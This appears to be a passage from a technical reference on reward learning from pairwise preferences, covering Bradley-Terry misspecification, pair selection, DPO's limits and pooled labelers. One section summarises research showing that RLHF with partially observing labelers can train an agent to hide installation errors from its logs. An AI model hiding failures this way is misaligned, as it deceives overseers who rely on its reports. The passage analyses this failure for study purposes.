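If the contributions are not additive, the learner can draw a false conclusion even when every label is correct. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 0, 4 and 10, so the rewrite, with an average of 5, is better than the patch. Documentation adds 1 to a broken program, 7 to a partly working one and 2 to a fully working one. It adds the most to the partly working program because it warns users which functions fail.

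| Program | True reward | Additive reward that fits every label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| A with documentation | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| B with documentation | 11 | 11 |
| C with documentation | 12 | 15 |

Both columns put the six programs in the same order, so all 15 possible comparisons fit an additive reward in which B is worth 6. A learner that assumes additivity will conclude that the gap between A and B is the larger one and choose the patch. These labels can't expose the problem, though comparisons that include more levels of documentation might.

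Bisection is especially vulnerable to a wrong model because it includes no redundant questions. Any sequence of ten answers is consistent with some w, so the learner ends up with an interval of width 1/1024 even if the reward is not a weighted sum. The learner could check this assumption by testing the same threshold with two different pairs. Comparing (0.5, 0) with (0, 0.5) tests the same threshold as comparing (1, 0.5) with (0.5, 1), so different answers would refute the assumption. With passive data, the result of fitting the wrong model also depends on how often each kind of pair occurs.

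### Wide margins and close pairs

The bisection deliberately seeks out near-ties, while other results suggest that near-ties are the hardest pairs to learn from. Pukdee and colleagues identify two quantities that govern how many labels a learner needs. One is the connectivity degree, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the responses that matter. The other is the margin, the true reward gap between two responses. A reward model can put two responses in the wrong order only if its error in the gap is at least as large as the gap itself. Their Theorem 6.8 turns this into a bound that holds with high probability for every positive k:

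accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true gap of at least k) − D · complexity/(k² · connectivity)

D is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and shrinks with more labels. To see where k² comes from, suppose the mean squared error of the fitted gaps is 0.01. Then at most 0.01/k² of the pairs can have an error of k or more. If every true gap is at least 0.5, the reward model orders at least 96% of pairs correctly. If the gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the same argument gives a lower bound of only 74%.

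Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of margins with 16 synthetic items and a small neural network, using labels that followed the Bradley–Terry model. They compared a reward with uneven gaps between items to one that kept the same order but spaced the items evenly. The network learned the order more accurately when the items were evenly spaced, particularly with few labels and on the closest pairs. This advantage shrank as the number of labels grew.

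Another experiment multiplied the reward by different factors and used the distribution of rejected responses that maximised connectivity. This increased connectivity at every scale, but it improved accuracy only when the reward gaps were large. When the gaps were small, the labels were too close to random for a better choice of pairs to help, a problem that does not arise with an exact labeler.

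Wide margins are not always better, even with a Bradley–Terry labeler. Suppose the reward is a single feature multiplied by an unknown weight, which is really 1. The table shows how many labels the learner needs to estimate the weight with a standard error of 0.1:

| Reward gap in each pair | Better response wins | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 40,100 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 509 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 228 |
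| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

The labels are nearly random at a gap of 0.1. At a gap of 10, the labeler nearly always picks the better response, whether the weight is 0.9 or 1.1. An exact labeler would pick the better response in every row, which reveals only that the weight is positive.

With several features, a pair can differ a lot in its features and still be almost tied in reward, like a long vague answer and a short precise one. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use a standard formula for the information in one Bradley–Terry label:

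p(1 − p) · zzᵀ

where z is the difference in features and p the probability that the first response wins. The factor p(1 − p) is largest for ties, and zzᵀ is largest for responses with very different features. They compare an uninformative pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which says little about how good either player is.

Their preferred method, D-optimality, sums these matrices over each batch of pairs and chooses the batch whose sum has the largest determinant. In the earlier example where length and accuracy always rise together, the determinant is zero for any number of pairs, so this rule would select a pair in which they don't. Shen and colleagues applied it to the last layer of a reward model, using the model's current estimates of p. Across three language models and two datasets, two versions of D-optimality performed best and most consistently among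 eight selection rules. The alternatives included choosing the pairs closest to a predicted tie and those with the widest predicted gap.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimality is a poor match when the goal is to order every pair correctly, because it reduces uncertainty about the weights even for pairs whose order is already clear. Their greedy rule computes a confidence interval for each pair's reward gap and selects the pair whose interval would have to shrink most before it excluded zero. A pair with an interval from −0.5 to 0.5 still needs labels, but one with a wider interval from 1 to 5 does not.

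The paper's example has d pairs, each depending on a separate weight. The gap is ε for one pair and 1 for the rest. A rule that looks only at the width of the intervals needs on the order of d/ε² labels, because it gives every pair as many labels as the hardest one needs. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². For 1,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 1,100 labels instead of 100,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. With an exact labeler, one label per pair would be enough. Whether the close pair is worth the extra labels depends on how the reward will be used, since choosing the wrong response there loses only 0.1 in reward.

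### Comparing answers to different prompts

Labelers normally compare two responses to the same prompt, but the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't require this. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested pairs of responses to different prompts. They used six language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, prompts from two Anthropic datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness, and an existing reward model as the labeler. The labeler judged 40,000 pairs with Bradley–Terry noise. They evaluated each reward model trained on these labels by having it pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts, then scoring its picks with the labeler's reward.

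Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. When each same-prompt pair was the two middle-ranked responses, training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. When each pair was the best and worst responses, cross-prompt pairs made little difference. In randomly drawn same-prompt pairs, the average gap between the two responses was close to that in the middle-ranked pairs, so this training problem is probably common in practice.

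The longer version of the paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), explains that cross-prompt pairs have wider reward gaps on average, so a noisy labeler orders more of them correctly. If the rewards of responses to a prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, a Bradley–Terry labeler orders 67.5% of random same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average reward also varies between prompts with a variance of 1, the total variance is 2 and the labeler orders 72.5% of cross-prompt pairs correctly. With a variance of 3 between prompts, this rises to 77.8%.

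This benefit depends on noise, since an exact labeler gets every pair right either way. The same paper's bound on the error in a reward gap becomes looser as the labeler's choices become more one-sided, which is a reason to prefer close pairs.

### Whether cross-prompt pairs fix the zero points

Same-prompt comparisons leave an unknown shift b(x) in the reward for each prompt x. A cross-prompt comparison depends on the difference between two of these shifts, so it provides information about that difference. In the earlier example, the responses to one prompt have true rewards of 3 and 2 but reward model scores of 1 and 0, while the responses to another have true rewards of 1 and 0 but scores of 2 and 1. The reward model predicts that a labeler will prefer the worse response to the first prompt over the better response to the second 11.9% of the time, but a Bradley–Terry labeler would do so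 73.1% of the time, so cross-prompt labels would reveal the error. If such comparisons link all the prompts, directly or through other prompts, unlimited labels determine every shift up to one constant for the whole dataset.

An exact labeler's comparisons across prompts reveal a single ranking of all the responses. That ranking is enough to select the best 30% of a pool, but not always enough to decide which prompt's response to improve. Suppose the two responses to one prompt have rewards of 0 and 3, and the two responses to another have rewards of 10 and 11. The ranking would be the same if the rewards were 0 and 1 for the first prompt and 10 and 13 for the second. A policy that can give the better response to only one prompt should choose the first prompt under the original rewards, where it gains 3 instead of 1, and the second prompt under the alternative rewards, where the gains are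 reversed.

Sun and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether cross-prompt labels determine the shifts b(x) in practice. It picked the best of 500 responses to each prompt, and b(x) doesn't affect that choice, so the measured gains must come from better rankings within prompts. The labeler was itself a reward model, and if it learned only from same-prompt comparisons, its training didn't determine its zero point for each prompt.

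Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured selection across prompts, but they supplied the zero points through average ratings instead of cross-prompt pairs. On HelpSteer2, they trained 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on the same preference pairs with different losses. The model that also learned each pair's average rating selected responses rated 0.180 points higher than those selected by a Bradley–Terry model. Judging by a version that learned the rating gaps but not the averages, only 0.060 points of this gain came from the averages. They also tested WildReward-8B, which was trained on signs of user satisfaction to make its scores comparable across prompts. The responses it selected had an average rating of 3.24, within the range for the six ordinary reward models.

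Cross-prompt labels can also be ambiguous. If a labeler is asked whether a good limerick is better than a mediocre explanation of a drug's side effects, they might judge how well each answer does its job or how much each matters to the user. These criteria define different rewards, with different values of b(x). The labeler can answer without error only if the developer has said which one to use.

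### Choosing pairs while the policy trains

During training, a developer can change which pairs the labeler sees by changing how the policy generates responses. In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) start from a mismatch between the two stages of learning. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the difference between the true and fitted choice probabilities, while the gradient of the policy's true objective depends on the difference between the true and fitted reward gaps. The two gradients can point in different directions because the same error in a reward gap changes the choice probability much less when the gap is large.

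Their method changes how often each kind of pair occurs so that the two gradients approximately agree. Half the time, both responses come from the current policy. The other half, one comes from a version pushed further away from the reference policy and the other from a version pulled back towards it. For each next token, with h standing for the policies' unnormalised log-probabilities, the two versions use

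(1 + β)h_current − β · h_reference and (1 − β)h_current + β · h_reference

With β = 0.1, the value used in the experiments, the adjustment is small. If there are two possible tokens, and the current policy gives the first a probability of 60% and the reference policy gives it 40%, the two versions give it 61.9% and 58.0%. Such differences can add up over a long response.

Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, using an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a Bradley–Terry labeler. They compared PILAF with three other ways of choosing pairs, both with new labels collected in large rounds and with new labels collected at every training step. The rewards below come from the same reward model that labeled the pairs.

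| How the pairs were chosen | Large rounds: reward | Large rounds: KL | Every step: reward | Every step: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −4.96 | 21.50 |
| Best and worst of eight by the policy's own DPO reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −5.54 | 12.35 |
| One from the current policy, one from the reference policy | −10.51 | 22.86 | −6.42 | 16.46 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −4.88 | 15.42 |

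PILAF reached the highest reward in both settings. When labels were collected in large rounds, it beat ordinary sampling by 0.36, which corresponds to winning about 59% of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. It matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training, which also saves labels. With new labels at every step, it gained little reward over ordinary sampling but needed a much smaller KL divergence. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation on average, so the method is most useful when labels are expensive.

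The savings assume that the labeler follows the Bradley–Terry model. PILAF's argument for matching the two gradients relies on the slope of the logistic function, so it does not hold for an exact labeler, whose choices do not change gradually with the reward gap. The choice of pairs still determines which comparisons the learner sees.

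## Fitting the wrong model of how a labeler chooses

PILAF, like nearly every method for learning from noisy choices, relies on the labeler following the Bradley–Terry model. But a labeler can answer every question faithfully and still follow a different rule. The learner then misinterprets correct answers, and more data only makes its estimate of the wrong reward more precise.

### When choice frequencies fit a Bradley–Terry model

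Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a labeler picks one response over another are e raised to the difference in reward. For three responses A, B and C, the odds therefore multiply:

odds(B over A) × odds(C over B) = odds(C over A)

In Proposition 4.2, Pukdee and colleagues give the general condition. Let P(x,y,y′) be the share of records in which y beat y′ on prompt x. Some reward reproduces all the choice frequencies if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every compared pair,

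P(x,y,y′) / P(x,y′,y) = h(x,y) / h(x,y′)

The reward is then log h. An exact labeler never meets this condition, because the ratio on the left is infinite or zero whenever the two rewards differ.

By Theorem 4.4, the data always meet this condition if the developer draws the winner from one distribution, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. The frequencies then fit a Bradley–Terry model with reward log(p₊/p₋), and this procedure can produce any set of Bradley–Terry frequencies. A developer who takes all winners from a strong model and all losers from a weak one therefore meets the condition, but one who creates each winner by editing the loser probably doesn't, since the winner then depends on the loser.

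The fitted reward can differ from the true one even when the condition holds. Suppose the strong model gives response A 60% of the time and B 40%, while the weak model gives A 20% and B 80%. Among records that compare the two, A wins 85.7%, and the fit puts A 1.79 above B. That gap measures how typical A is of the strong model, including any stylistic habits unrelated to quality. A perfect fit also doesn't prove that the link function is logistic, as the earlier example with two link functions showed.

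### What the fit returns when no reward reproduces the choices

If the frequencies violate the condition, the fit still returns a reward, which Theorem 5.2 identifies. Apart from constants, the Bradley–Terry loss is the average KL divergence between the labeler's choice probabilities and the fitted ones, with each compared pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. With unlimited data, the learner therefore ends up with the Bradley–Terry model that minimizes this average, and which model that is depends on the mix of pairs.

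At the minimum, the fitted reward predicts the correct total number of wins for every response:

sum over opponents j of w_ij · (σ(r̂_i − r̂_j) − p_ij) = 0

Here w_ij is the share of comparisons between i and j, and p_ij is the probability that the labeler picks i. The model can be wrong about every pair as long as the errors for each response cancel.

In the repair example, suppose the true rewards are 0 for the broken program (A), 5.5 for the partly working one (B) and 10 for the fully working one (C). The patch is then better than the even-odds rewrite, which averages 5. Suppose also that the labeler's link function is a straight line, so the probability of picking the better program is 50% plus 4 percentage points for each unit of difference in reward. The odds of B over A and C over B multiply to about 5.5, but the odds of C over A are 9, so no Bradley–Terry model fits.

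| | Labeler | Fit if each pair is a third of the data | Fit if B against C is 2% and the other pairs are 49% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| B chosen over A | 72% | 74.5% | 72.4% |
| C chosen over B | 68% | 70.5% | 76.8% |
| C chosen over A | 90% | 87.5% | 89.6% |
| Rewards of A, B and C | 0, 5.5, 10 | 0, 1.07, 1.94 | 0, 0.96, 2.16 |
| Average reward of the rewrite | 5 | 0.97 | 1.08 |

The learner correctly prefers the patch with the even mix but prefers the rewrite with the uneven one, even though the labeler answered every question by the same rule. The fit puts most of the error on the pair that has very little weight. For a Bradley–Terry labeler, both mixes would have given the same reward.

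With three responses and a strictly increasing link function, the fit can distort the gaps between rewards but can't reverse their order. A reversal becomes possible with four responses. Suppose the same labeler judges responses W, X, Y and Z, with true rewards of 10, 9.5, 5 and 0, and compares only W with Y, Y with Z, and X with Z. The better response wins 70%, 70% and 88% of the time, respectively. The fitted rewards, measured from Z, are 0.85 for Y, 1.69 for W and 1.99 for X, so X is wrongly ranked above W. These rewards reproduce all three frequencies exactly, and the comparisons form no loop in which the odds could disagree, so the data contain no evidence that the link function is wrong.

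Pukdee and colleagues tested the theorem on synthetic data. They started with choices that followed a known reward, then changed them so that some responses beat each other in cycles, while each response's total wins stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted reward was about as close to the known one with the cycles (a root-mean-square error of 0.073) as without them (0.098). But its predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the cycles, compared with 2.8 without them. More data could not remove the larger error, because no single reward can describe a cycle.

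### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

A learner can also have the right link function but apply it to the wrong quantity. For segments of an agent's behaviour, the usual quantity is the sum of rewards:

P(segment 1 chosen) = σ(sum of rewards in 1 − sum of rewards in 2)

The regret model that Knox and colleagues propose replaces this sum with a measure of how good the decisions were:

P(segment 1 chosen) = σ(regret of 2 − regret of 1)

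regret of a segment = sum over its steps of V*(s) − Q*(s,a)

V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, and Q*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a there and acting optimally afterwards. A step has zero regret if its action was optimal. If nothing is random and there is no discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, and the regret of a segment is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards + V*(end))

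They illustrate the difference with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts out heading for a crash but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of −50 and a scrape has a reward of −1. The rewards then add up to 0 in the first clip and −1 in the second, so a labeler who adds up rewards picks the first clip 73.1% of the time. But the first car went from a state worth 0 to one worth −50, which is a regret of 50. The second car did the best it could, so its regret is 0, and a labeler who judges by regret almost always picks the second clip.

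An unlimited number of choices based on regret always identifies the optimal policies, whereas choices based on sums of rewards may not. The proof by Knox and colleagues (Theorem 3.1) assumes that labelers compare all segments of a given length and that the learner knows they judge by regret. The choices then rank the segments by regret. The top segments have zero regret, so they contain only optimal actions. Any other reward that explains all the choices must produce the same ranking, with the same segments at the top. Those segments include every optimal action in every state, so both rewards have the same optimal policies. The proof uses only the order of the regrets, so it holds for exact choices, logistic noise, or any other link function under which labelers choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time.

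Even when each segment is a single step, choices based on regret depend on the discount factor γ, while choices based on summed rewards do not. In the earlier example, an agent can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 2 two steps later. A labeler who sees only the first step and goes by rewards compares 1 with 0, and picks the immediate reward 73.1% of the time whatever γ is. A labeler who goes by regret picks it 35% of the time if γ = 0.9, when waiting is worth 1.62, and 62% of the time if γ = 0.5, when waiting is worth 0.5.

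To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers play a delivery game on a grid. They taught the workers the game's rewards as sums of money, then asked them to choose between pairs of three-step segments. Excluding people who misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the sum-of-rewards model and 0.69 for a coin toss. Neither model predicts these choices well, partly because people could also answer that two segments were equally good. But among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the segment that led to a better position, which the sum-of-rewards model cannot explain.

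The regret model also needed less data to produce good policies. With between 18 and 91 preferences, it led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the sum-of-rewards model did. With 181 or more, both always did, but the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the sum-of-rewards model, and without those pairs it did worse than acting at random. The game had no randomness, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer a good decision that turned out badly to a lucky mistake.

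### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret, a developer who fits the usual model learns the optimal advantage function rather than a reward. This function, A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), is the negative of a step's regret. The same loss would recover the reward if people compared sums of rewards. The paper uses this result to investigate why the usual assumption works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

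If A* is exact, using it as the reward preserves the optimal policies in the environment where labelers made their comparisons. The advantage is zero for optimal actions and negative for all others, so the highest possible total is zero, and only an optimal policy reaches it. In the maze where each step has a reward of −1, a step towards the exit has an advantage of 0, and a step away has an advantage of −2 because the agent wastes that step and another walking back. A* equals the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V*, averaged over the possible next states.

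Equal-length comparisons don't determine the constant added to every step, and that constant can still make the agent behave badly. If the fit adds 0.5 to every step, one step away from the exit and one step back total −1, and the agent still leaves the maze. If it adds 1.5, the two steps total +1, and the agent paces back and forth forever. A developer can avoid this by choosing the action with the highest fitted value in each state instead of treating the fitted function as a reward. This gives the right policy whatever the constant is.

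Changing the environment is riskier. Suppose the agent is five steps from the maze's exit, and someone opens a second exit two steps away in the opposite direction. The true reward favours the new exit by 3. The learned function still gives −2 for the first step towards it. Correct shaping would offset that by giving +5 for the step through the new door, but no labeler ever compared that step, so its score depends on how the network generalises.

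### Labelers who see only part of what happened

People who evaluate a software agent often see only a log or a final answer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a labeler who forms a belief about what probably happened and then chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the expected return under that belief in place of the true return. The labeler reasons sensibly from what they see, so the error comes from a learner that assumes they saw everything the agent did.

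In the paper's main example, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. The attempt succeeds half the time. The agent can log errors as usual or hide them. A success brings the total return to 11, a logged failure to −4 and a hidden failure to −5, while stopping after the drivers gives 1. If the log mentions only the drivers, the labeler cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure. A labeler who considers both equally likely values such a log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

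| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average return | Average return as the labeler judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Standard RLHF learns the last column, so it trains the agent to hide errors. A hidden failure looks better to the labeler (−2) than a logged one (−4). The training rewards hiding errors unless the labeler considers a hidden failure more than five times as likely as stopping.

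A labeler who is too suspicious causes a different failure. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop. But a labeler who is 90% sure that a silent log hides an error values stopping at −4.4 and a logged attempt at −2.5, which is the attempt's true value. The agent therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, because the log shows the labeler that nothing was hidden.

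Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, where the policy makes the labeler overestimate it more, and the second overjustification, where the policy gives up true return to keep the labeler from underestimating it. Theorem 4.5 applies to every environment in which the state fully determines what the labeler sees. If the policy that looks best to the labeler is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best has at least one of these failures. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens or how much return is lost.

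A learner that knows the labeler's beliefs can only partly correct for them. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched off error messages. If the labeler considers both cases equally likely, the learner can infer only the average of the two returns from the labeler's choices. The true returns, 11 for each, fit the data, but so do returns of 1 for the normal installation and 21 for the one with hidden errors. Training on the latter returns would again teach the agent to hide errors.

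In general, the choices can't rule out a change to the return if it averages to zero under the labeler's beliefs for each possible observation and some reward function can produce it. They also can't rule out a constant added to all returns, but that is harmless. Lang and colleagues trained small simulated agents with a learner that was given the labeler's exact beliefs. It found the optimal policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, which is the one in the table, it still learned to hide errors.

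### Which mistakes a learner can afford

The framework from the start of this reference gives a test for when a wrong model is harmless. Suppose the learner assumes that a reward R produces the data f(R), but the labeler actually produces f′(R). If the data fit the assumed model at all, the learner returns some R̂ with

f(R̂) = f′(R)

The mistake is harmless for a given purpose if R̂ and R always lead to the same policy. Not knowing the temperature is harmless for finding the optimal policy, but not for training a policy with a fixed KL penalty β. Mistaking regret for a sum of rewards is also harmless for finding the optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same and the constant per step is right. In the example of the agent that hides its errors, the mistake is harmful because R̂ and R lead to different policies.

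*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to find the necessary and sufficient conditions for this kind of robustness in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a person's behaviour instead of their comparisons. Common models in that field assume that people act optimally, or that better actions are exponentially more likely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, extended the question to errors above a chosen threshold. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. This doesn't imply that a typical small mistake causes a large error, and their theorems do not cover pairwise comparisons.

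When the reward gap between two responses is large, a small error in the assumed choice model can greatly change the fitted gap. A Bradley–Terry labeler picks a response whose reward is 10 higher 99.995% of the time. If the actual labeler's choice probability levels off at 99.9%, a Bradley–Terry fit gives a gap of 6.9. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point in choice frequency thus shrinks the estimate by almost a third. For a true gap of 1, a change of the same size would shift the estimate by only about 0.005.

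Lang and colleagues prove a more reassuring result for errors about what the labeler believes. If the correct beliefs would determine the return up to a constant, then sufficiently small errors in the assumed beliefs cause at most proportional errors in the inferred return. The factor of proportionality can be large if the choices barely distinguish some returns from others. The theorem doesn't apply to cases like the CUDA example, where the choices don't determine the return even with the correct beliefs.

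### When DPO's policy cannot express the reward

The learner can also recover the wrong reward from a perfect Bradley–Terry labeler if its class of rewards is too narrow. The proof that DPO can represent every reward, up to a prompt-level shift, assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to any responses, which a network with a limited number of parameters can't do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then performs the same kind of weighted projection as before. It finds the closest reward among those the policy can express, and the mix of pairs determines which one is closest.

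Their example has one prompt with three responses, which we can call good, fair and poor, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to

e^(−θ) for good, e^θ for fair, and 1 for poor

The reference policy has θ = 0 and gives each response with probability 1/3. Raising the probability of the fair response always lowers that of the good one. The rewards DPO can represent with this policy have the form (−α, α, 0), where α = βθ, and the true reward doesn't fit that form even after adding a constant to every reward.

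If nearly all the comparisons are between fair and poor, DPO matches their true gap of 1 by setting α = 1, which makes the good response less likely. With β = 1, the results are:

| Policy | Good | Fair | Poor | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, only fair against poor | 9% | 67% | 24% | 0.85 |
| DPO, each pair equally often | 48% | 21% | 31% | 1.17 |
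| Best policy of this form for the true reward and KL penalty | 66% | 9% | 25% | 1.42 |

In the second row, training on unlimited, correctly modelled choices made the policy worse than it was at the start. DPO also moves in the wrong direction on somewhat less lopsided data, as long as fair against poor makes up more than about 65% of the comparisons and the other two pairs are equally common. The reference policy gives all three responses equally often, so a lack of coverage is not the cause. Gopalan and colleagues point out that the example meets Song and colleagues' global coverage condition with C = 3.

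Two-stage RLHF with the same limited policy would avoid this if its reward model were flexible enough to learn the true reward. The policy's limits would then affect only the second stage, which maximises the right objective as far as the policy allows, so the trained policy couldn't have a lower average reward than the reference policy. In DPO, the same limits distort what the learner infers from the comparisons.

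The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implied reward of each response in the training data. The offsets help fit the labels but must not change which direction of training is best for the policy, at least for small steps away from the reference policy. In the example, the good and fair responses must therefore have the same offset. With an offset of 1.5 for both and α = −0.5, the implied rewards are exactly 2, 1 and 0, so the fit no longer depends on the mix of pairs. For large β, RLHF would find the same policy as AuxDPO. At β = 1, the AuxDPO policy gets an average reward of 1.20, well short of 1.42, because the theory describes only policies close to the reference.

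The example proves only that DPO can fail in this way. Gopalan and colleagues note that a language model typically has far more parameters than there are training pairs. Such a model may be able to match the gaps in all its training pairs at once, even if it can't represent the true reward on every possible response.

Their experiments suggest that the offsets are useful in practice. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained on questions from MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. These gains alone don't show that DPO's restricted rewards were the problem, since the offsets could help in other ways, such as by absorbing label noise. Tests on smaller models, where they trained only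 the last layer or a small set of added parameters, provide more specific evidence. AuxDPO clearly outperformed DPO in those tests, as one would expect if the policy's limits were the problem.

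## Pooling labelers who are each right about their own preferences

The sections so far have assumed that all the answers reflect one reward, but real datasets combine answers from many people who want different things. Even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly for their own reward, a single reward fitted to everyone's answers can rank responses differently from the average of their rewards, which researchers usually take as the group's true reward.

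### Faithful labelers whose pooled answers fit no reward

Suppose two labelers each judge half of the comparisons between responses A, B and C. The first assigns them rewards of 0, 2 and 4, respectively, and the second values all three equally.

| Comparison | First labeler | Second labeler | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| B chosen over A | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% |
| C chosen over B | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% |
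| C chosen over A | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% |

If the comparisons came from a single Bradley–Terry labeler, the odds in the first two rows would multiply to the odds in the third. Here their product is 4.97, but the odds of C over A are only 2.86. If every pair is equally common, the fitted Bradley–Terry model places neighbouring responses 0.63 apart in reward, although the average gap across labelers is 1.

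The order in that example is at least correct, but with three labelers who make no mistakes, there may be no consistent order to recover. Suppose the first ranks A above B above C, the second B above C above A, and the third C above A above B. Two out of three then prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. To match these frequencies, a reward would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, each by log 2, or 0.69. These gaps add up to 2.08, but gaps around a loop must add up to zero. The fit therefore gives all three responses the same score, and the trained policy stays at the reference policy. The result would be the same even if the first labeler cared ten times as much as the other two.

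### Counting wins instead of averaging rewards

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeler's identity. They prove that the link between the Bradley–Terry loss and the Borda count described earlier holds for any hidden context. If every pair is equally common, the fitted reward model ranks responses by their average share of wins.

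The proof uses the fact, from the previous section, that the reward model predicts the correct total number of wins for each response at the minimum of the loss. If A scores higher than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every third response and wins more than half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's, and so is its actual total.

Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose that leaving out the grant information raises the reward by 1 for the 80% of users with high incomes and lowers it by 20 for the other 20%. The average effect is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 20 = −3.2. Exact labelers still prefer the answer without the information 80% of the time, which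 gives it a fitted advantage of 1.39. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often and β = 1, training raises the share of answers without the information from 50% to 80% and lowers the average reward by 0.96.

With Bradley–Terry noise, the minority's preferred answer still loses here. High-income users would choose the answer without the information 73.1% of the time and low-income users almost never would, so it would still win 58.5% of comparisons. Increasing the low-income users' loss from 20 to 200 would change almost no labels, because they already reject that answer in nearly every comparison. The noise would change which answer wins only if the majority's gain were below about 0.51.

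The fit can also go wrong when the majority is right about every pair, as in this example from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof of Proposition 3.3, with exact labelers:

| Response | Reward | Average reward | Share of wins, counting a tie with itself | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
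| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

Labelers prefer response A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. In each pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average reward. But B's win rates add up to 1.3 and A's to only 1.2, because B beats C so often. In effect, each person contributes a response's percentile in their own ranking, so a reward of 10 from one person counts no more than a reward of 3 from another if each is for that person's top response.

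Theorem 3.2 shows that if people's rewards vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response, the fitted order matches the order of average reward, except for unusual distributions. The two orders can differ when some responses divide people more than other responses do, like A in the table.

### What anonymous answers leave open

Another loss function would not solve the problem, because if each label comes from a new, anonymous person, two populations can produce identical data even when different options have the higher average reward. Suppose everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, and 20% of people prefer B to A by 4 while the other 80% prefer A to B by 0.49. B then wins 50% of comparisons, and its average reward is 0.41 higher. In a second population with these preferences reversed, B also wins 50%, but A's average reward is 0.41 higher.

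Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this impossibility for exact labelers. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) extend it to any continuous model of choice. They also show how the ranking depends on which responses the developer includes in the comparisons, as it did for a misspecified link function. In one example, half the population has rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for three responses, and the other half has 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. With these rewards fixed and unlimited data, DPO ranks the second response first if the third makes up 2% of those sampled for comparison, but puts the first response on top if that share rises to 4%.

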